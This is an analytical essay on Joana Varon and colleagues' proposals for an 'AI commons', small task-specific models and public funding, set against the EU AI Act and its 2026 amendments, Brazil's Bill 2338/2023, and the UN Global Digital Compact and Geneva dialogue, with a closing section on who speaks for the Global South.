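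Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed that the dominant stories about AI come from science fiction. But the origin of a fear does not determine whether it is justified. Science fiction also did not always favour the colonisers, and some of it encouraged readers in colonising countries to imagine being colonised themselves. The word "robot" comes from a word for forced labour and first appeared in *R.U.R.*, a play about workers who revolt. In *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells compares the Martian invasion to what European settlers did to the people of Tasmania.

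### The AI commons

Varon and colleagues use "AI commons" as an umbrella term for post-capitalist ways of developing AI. They left the definition open so that communities could add to it. To find out who might build such a commons, they searched between July and December 2023 for organisations in Africa, the Americas and Europe that approached AI from decolonial, feminist, antiracist, Indigenous or similar perspectives. They began with their own networks and earlier surveys. They also asked ChatGPT for names, but many of the organisations it listed did not exist.

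The search produced 234 entities, including 118 civil society organisations, 57 academic institutions and 10 cooperatives. Fifteen are large technology companies, which the researchers included because of their influence on the field, so at most 219 are potential allies. The G20 brief gives a total of 247 and cites the study under a different title, perhaps from an earlier draft.

Varon and colleagues call their work a brief scan, not a full survey. They relied mostly on websites, largely accepted what organisations said about themselves, and did no interviews. They left out the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East because they lacked the languages and local knowledge. Of the entities they found, 47% are in North America, which they interpret as a geopolitical gap in the field. Some of that gap may come from the method, since searching websites favours groups that can afford a good website.

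They also found a "chasm" between criticising or imagining AI and building it. Most of the organisations that developed language models were private companies. The brief proposes to change every part of the chain:

| Part of the chain | Now, according to the brief | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies take it without consent | Cooperatives and public trusts control it, with full consent |
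| Models | One model for everything | Small models for specific needs |
| Data work | Hidden and exploitative | Worker cooperatives with fair pay |
| Ownership | A few firms in the Global North | Many local firms, cooperatives and public bodies |
| Social effects | Automated inequality | Less harm and more accountability |
| Environment | Growing consumption and damage | A smaller footprint |

The last row, on minerals, is the vaguest, even though the supply chain begins there. A cooperative's computers also contain mined metals, and *AI Commons* proposes little to address this beyond research into more sustainable electronics.

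A data cooperative is an organisation whose members decide together who may use their data and for what. It could provide the institution that Varon and Peña's idea of collective consent lacks. Patients, for example, could refuse a company access to their pooled health records or charge for it. A cooperative would help SISBÉN applicants less, because they would still have to give the state their data to receive benefits.

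To bring about the change, the brief asks G20 governments to:

- give priority in public procurement to data cooperatives, platform cooperatives and small or medium-sized local firms;
- pay for education and exchange among researchers from the Global South;
- direct research money to shared infrastructure and to cooperatives of data workers;
- take shares, preferably controlling ones, in companies built with public funding, or at least require open publication of the research they fund;
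- stop large companies from appropriating open resources that communities have made, such as language datasets;
- support communities' data sovereignty, meaning their authority over their own data.

Some of these measures conflict with each other. If a publicly funded team releases a Twi dataset under an open licence, Google can use it as freely as a start-up in Accra. Varon and colleagues recognise this and call for more debate about when openness only benefits large companies. The team could use a licence that excludes large companies, but then the dataset would no longer be open in the usual sense. Public ownership may also conflict with community control. In Salta, the provincial government itself promoted the system, so a majority public share would not have given the girls on its list more say.

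### Small models

The brief's main evidence for small models concerns translation. Meta claimed that a single model could translate 200 languages, 54 of them African, at the highest standard. Hadgu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the model and its data had faults in Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa, and in two dialects of Twi, a language of Ghana. Systems from two local organisations, Lesan and Ghana NLP, did better. Potential investors nevertheless assumed that Meta had made such organisations obsolete, and put less money into them.

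Gebru's institute was organising a federation with both organisations, so the brief is not a neutral source. Meta's model was also specialised for translation, so Hadgu and colleagues were comparing a translator for many languages with translators for a few. Their result is weak evidence about general-purpose models, which have improved a great deal since 2023. To find out which system a Tigrinya speaker should use today, someone would have to give general-purpose and specialised models the same texts and ask native speakers to judge the results. Whichever does better, a large company's announcement can scare off a rival's investors before anyone has run such a test.

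Energy use is a better argument for task-specific models. Luccioni and colleagues, whom the brief cites on data centres, found in 2023 that general-purpose generative models used far more energy than task-specific ones for the same task. A farmers' cooperative that wants to recognise one crop disease in photographs does not need a general-purpose model.

But *AI Commons* also contains a good counterexample: Microsoft's Seeing AI, a free app that reads documents aloud, recognises banknotes and describes what is in front of a blind user. It was the only project for people with disabilities that Varon and colleagues found. They praise it, and concede that such systems take a lot of money, time and data to build. A blind user cannot know in advance what will need describing, so a collection of narrow models would work badly.

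### Who would pay for computing power

Small models need less computing power, but someone still has to pay for it. The brief proposes that the G20 fund shared infrastructure, but it doesn't estimate the cost or divide it among governments. *AI Commons* also appeals to foundations, two of which, One Project and the Ford Foundation, supported the study. Grants can pay for a prototype, but a translation service needs money every month for years. Two of the seven data cooperatives and similar projects that *AI Commons* offers as examples had already dissolved.

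Without steady funding, small groups depend on the companies they want to replace. Varon and colleagues note that artists and journalists experiment with AI on Google Colab, a service that gives users access to Google's computers. They also write that large companies fund conferences, university research and civil society organisations, and that discussing the effects of this money is still taboo.

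Public procurement seems the most practical of the brief's proposals because it gives local firms regular income. If Ghana's health ministry bought Twi translation from a local firm, the firm could plan ahead and rent or share computers. But whenever a large company offered the same service cheaply or for free, the ministry would have to pay the local firm's higher price. Poorer governments can least afford this, so the plan probably requires transfers from the richer G20 members.

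### The compost engineers

In their manifesto, Varon and Egaña Rojas propose a prototype whose infrastructure is a wild garden at Silo, a rural arts and science centre in the mountains between Rio de Janeiro, Minas Gerais and São Paulo. The garden would have compost, fungi, water storage, solar panels and a simple laboratory with microscopes and sensors. In place of trained models, it would use inherited techniques such as fermentation, knitting and reading the phases of the moon, which the two collected from 25 women and trans people in Latin America. Local farmers would help design the garden. Four invited collaborators would then spend two months observing how its plants, fungi and microbes interact, and develop tools for repairing damaged land. A larger group would later test the results elsewhere, and an archive would document at least five tools. The manifesto describes a plan and contains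 no results. It does include a doubt about the equipment from Silo's director, Cinthia Mendonça, whose parents, who are farmers, thought the garden sensors she showed them were expensive and completely useless.

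## The EU AI Act, the UN and who takes part in making the rules

Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru want to support small, local developers, but these developers also work under rules that governments write. Their brief for T20 Brasil therefore also makes demands about regulation, after briefly criticizing EU law. They argue that laws based on risk assessment leave loopholes, and their examples from AI law are "high-risk" uses that remain legal for national security, for police and against migrants and refugees. They write that the same method failed in environmental law to protect the natural resources that limit climate change.

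They give no source for the claim about environmental law, and EU pesticide law is a counterexample. It requires manufacturers to show that a substance is safe before anyone may sell it, which is close to what the brief demands for AI. They cite the digital rights network EDRi for the loopholes. Readers can check these against the Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's changes.

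### Security, police and migration

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor runs it. Such systems are exempt even from the duties for high-risk AI. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act does apply if police use the same software for ordinary crime. According to a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, other laws may also limit the exemption, and national security is hard to separate from public security in practice.

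Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. A separate ban on software that infers emotions applies in workplaces and schools, but not in police stations or at borders.

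Police, migration and asylum authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU's database, so a refugee cannot look up which ones exist. Any AI component installed before August 2027 in the EU's own large databases, such as the asylum fingerprint system Eurodac, need not comply with the Act until the end of 2030.

The brief is therefore right about the gaps, but risk assessment did not cause all of them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the GDPR, which is built on individual rights, also excludes it. Lawmakers could have written the ban without the exceptions for police.

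Risk assessment better explains a problem that the brief does not mention. Developers of high-risk systems must list the risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But they only have to consider risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a system's purpose is itself harmful, as was arguably true of Salta's list of girls likely to become pregnant, changing the design does not remove the harm. EU lawmakers did ban some systems, such as those for certain forms of social scoring. They extended this short list in 2026, and the European Commission must review it every year, but people affected by a system cannot add it to the list themselves.

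*The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* supports the brief's general complaint, arguing that moving away from the GDPR's approach weakens the protection of human rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

The Act does little for people outside Europe. It covers AI systems that are sold or put into service in the EU, or whose output is used there. A European company that sold a welfare scoring tool only to a South American ministry would have no duties under the Act.

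### The law in December 2026

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in July, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, when the page was last updated. Raposo thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

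The delay affects systems like Alerta Niñez, which Varon and Peña studied. A European government that introduced such a system before December 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changed the design.

The amendments also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers described the non-consensual images as violence against women in particular. The brief had listed a "deepfake nude generator" among the present harms that governments were neglecting, so EU law has moved towards the brief's position on this point.

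### Proof before release

Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru object to requiring people with few resources to prove that a large company's product harmed them. They want "well-resourced multinational companies" to prove, before releasing their products, that they are harmless. OpenAI, for example, would have to show through independent auditors that it had not trained its models on data taken without credit, consent or compensation. Harm would include violations of economic and social rights, and damage to the environment.

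The EU AI Act addresses part of Varon's critique. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test and document them before release, but for most of the listed uses they will assess their own compliance. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which may show an artist where the data came from but not whether anybody agreed to its use. The Act leaves environmental sustainability, gender equality and the participation of affected groups in design mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

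The brief's demand is impossible to meet literally, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm. A drug company only has to show that a medicine is safe enough for a particular disease, but people use chatbots for almost anything. The demand works better for narrow systems and specific facts, such as where training data came from. For example, before using the model, Salta's government could have demanded evidence that the forecasts came true.

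Prior proof is also expensive. Google could easily afford an independent audit, but the cost could stop a small translation company in Accra from releasing anything and leave the market to the firms the brief is meant to weaken. The brief avoids this by addressing its demand to multinationals, although it sets no size threshold. But small developers can also build harmful systems, and a rule for multinationals alone would not have covered the two university centres that developed Alerta Niñez. The EU instead bases its duties on a system's use and makes some allowances for smaller firms. One could combine the two approaches by requiring independent proof for every system that ranks people for benefits or state intervention, and paying for small developers' audits from public funds.

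### Fines and bans

The brief compares current punishments to "a slap on the hand" and asks for fines in proportion to a company's revenue. EU law already allows such fines. For a banned practice, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €300 billion could therefore be fined up to €21 billion. For a small firm, the limit is the lower of the two figures, which is €140,000 on a turnover of €2 million. Most other violations carry a limit of 3% or €15 million. Authorities may impose much less than these maximums. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

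The brief's proposed bans go well beyond EU law. Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru want G20 governments to stop all public funding of military AI. They cite Project Nimbus, under which Google sold AI tools to Israel, and The Gospel, a system Israel's army used to select bombing targets in Gaza. Agreement is unlikely because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia.

They also want to ban police use of biometric systems, with no exceptions for migrants and refugees. The wording is too broad, because fingerprints are biometric data and a literal ban would stop police from comparing a print found at a burglary with their records. The three presumably mean facial recognition and similar surveillance.

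### Brazil's bill

*The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* predicts that other countries will copy the EU's method, which would spread its weaknesses to countries that had no say in it. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is a good test of that prediction. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

The Senate's text resembles the AI Act in its list of bans, its category of high-risk systems, and its ban on real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for police. But the senators also wrote a chapter on the rights of affected people. Everyone would have the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to privacy and non-discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The text would also ban autonomous weapons and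 provide for payment to creators whose works developers use for training. The payment provision is close to the brief's example of artists and OpenAI.

Brazil's senators adapted the European model more than they copied it, though they kept the kind of police exception the brief condemns. The rights would apply only after somebody had decided to use a system. A mother could contest the score that a programme like Alerta Niñez gave her child, but she could not use these rights to refuse the scoring.

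### The 2023 statement to the UN

Varon has said more about the UN than about the EU. In *Coding Rights and APC intervention at the GDC Americas Multistakeholder Consultation*, their statement to the Mexico City meeting on the Global Digital Compact, Varon and Betancourt (2023) begin by asking who holds the power. They argue that the UN's older goal of connecting everyone has become ambiguous because a few companies now profit from collecting data. For people who come online under these conditions, "inclusion" is likely to mean becoming targets of surveillance.

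They also argue that individual rights are not enough against monopolies, since people can barely refuse the terms of service. They propose collective rights, backed by international agreements and by organisations such as data unions. They want investment in education, research and infrastructure to make up for inequality within countries and the lasting effects of colonisation between them. Their other demands include breaking up monopolies and socio-environmental justice.

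The official record of the meeting, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2023), includes several of these demands and a link to the full text, but it garbles the main point. Varon and Betancourt had said that large technology companies have more political power than many, if not most, states. In the record this became "political power is higher in some states", so a diplomat who read only the summary would not have learned that Varon was describing the power of companies. The "extractivism patterns" on a map of mining also became "stratification patterns". Poor translation or hasty notes may have caused these errors.

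The consultation's main recommendations do contain related ideas. Participants wanted governments to study the effects on human rights before adopting automated systems, and to keep offline alternatives for people who prefer not to connect. The second resembles Peña and Varon's demand that people have the power to refuse when it comes to data. The recommendations do not include breaking up monopolies.

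UN member states adopted the Compact, which is not legally binding, in September 2024. It meets the statement's demands unevenly:

| Demand in 2023 | The Compact |
|---|---|
| Break up technology monopolies | Recognises concentrated market power as a problem, with no measures to break up companies |
| Limit or prohibit surveillance tools | Surveillance laws should comply with international law; no ban |
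| Address gender-based violence | Commitment to combat violence that technology enables or amplifies |
| Socio-environmental justice | Commitment to sustainability across a technology's life cycle |
| Human rights in AI | Cooperation on AI based on human rights law |
| Collective rights, such as through data unions | Not included |

Governments accepted the demands they could phrase as general commitments and left out those that would have taken power from particular companies or their own security services.

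### The Geneva dialogue

The Compact also provided for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights. The General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to non-military AI, so the brief's proposal on military funding was outside its scope.

Companies, researchers and civil society could take part alongside governments, but there had been concern months earlier about whether they could influence anything. In *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Lara Castro (2026), speaking for the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales, asked for people from the Global South to help set the agenda instead of attending "only for representational purposes". She also asked the UN to consider venues other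 than New York, where the 2027 meeting is due, because of the migration situation in the United States. People who cannot get a visa would be unable to attend there.

Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) is a joint position that civil society and academic organisations in Latin America prepared for Geneva. Thirty organisations contributed and 18 endorsed the final version. Coding Rights is not among the 18; it may have disagreed, or it may just not have been involved.

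Much of the position is in line with Varon's texts. It calls for better conditions for data workers, Indigenous peoples' consent to the use of their cultural heritage, the power for civil society to request independent audits, and bans without exceptions on remote biometric identification in public spaces and on lethal autonomous weapons. But the signatories count better "targeting of social policies" among AI's main opportunities, whereas Varon and Peña object to targeting itself. Even organisations that want Latin America to have more say do not share a single Latin American view.

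### Who speaks for the Global South

Varon argues for participation partly on grounds of fairness, since the people who bear the harm should have a say in the rules. She and Betancourt also argue that communities should take part in designing technologies and policies because they are best able to identify their own needs. They warn that including marginalised people without listening to them does more harm than good. The brief adds that groups working on decolonial ideas are more likely to prioritise social and environmental effects. That claim is based on the *AI Commons* survey, which relied mostly on organisations' own accounts of themselves.

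For Varon, feminist participation involves more than inviting women. She uses feminist theory to analyse who has power over a technology. According to Coding Rights, she spoke in Mexico City about gender-based political violence in all its intersections with race, sexuality and territory. By this standard, a delegation with equal numbers of men and women could still overlook domestic workers in favelas.

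UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is the best evidence against the claim that international AI policy ignores such concerns. It has chapters on gender and the environment. It recommends that governments set aside public money for gender-related programmes and assess AI's environmental impact across its life cycle, including the extraction of raw materials. It also contains a version of the brief's burden of proof. Before an application is used, there should be evidence that it will have the intended effect or that safeguards justify its use. Without such evidence, precaution should prevail, and AI should not be used where it would do disproportionate damage to the environment.

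The UNESCO Recommendation is closer in substance to Varon's position than the AI Act is, and 193 states agreed to it, most of them in the Global South. It therefore weakens the complaint that global rules leave out women and nature. But no court can enforce it, which strengthens the complaint that global rules do not bind anybody. UNESCO also offers governments a way to assess how ready they are for AI. According to Globethics, Brazil, Chile and at least a dozen other countries in the region have completed the assessment, but the signatories still have to urge governments to carry out the resulting recommendations.

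The agreement of so many states also leaves open whom each government represents. Within the Global South, for example, Brazil's government has courted data centres with tax breaks, while Roberto Anacé and others who live near one are trying to stop it. At the 2023 consultation, the Mexican official Martha Delgado said it was a mistake to assume that technological progress automatically brings well-being. The next day Javier López Casarín, a Mexican member of parliament on Varon's panel, said that there is no bad technology and that everything depends on how people use it.

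Varon and Peña's account allows for this, because they describe national elites who classify and exploit the poor within each country. More seats for southern governments would therefore not satisfy Varon's demand, and might work against it if those governments used the seats to attract investment. She wants affected communities to take part, and somebody has to choose who speaks for them. Organisations such as Coding Rights can bring evidence and arguments, but no community elected them.

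Indigenous peoples have an advantage here, as they do with collective consent. Many have their own institutions and a right to be consulted that does not depend on any AI policy. Brazil has ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may affect them directly. The convention is probably more useful to Anacé, who wants such consultation, than anything in the Compact.
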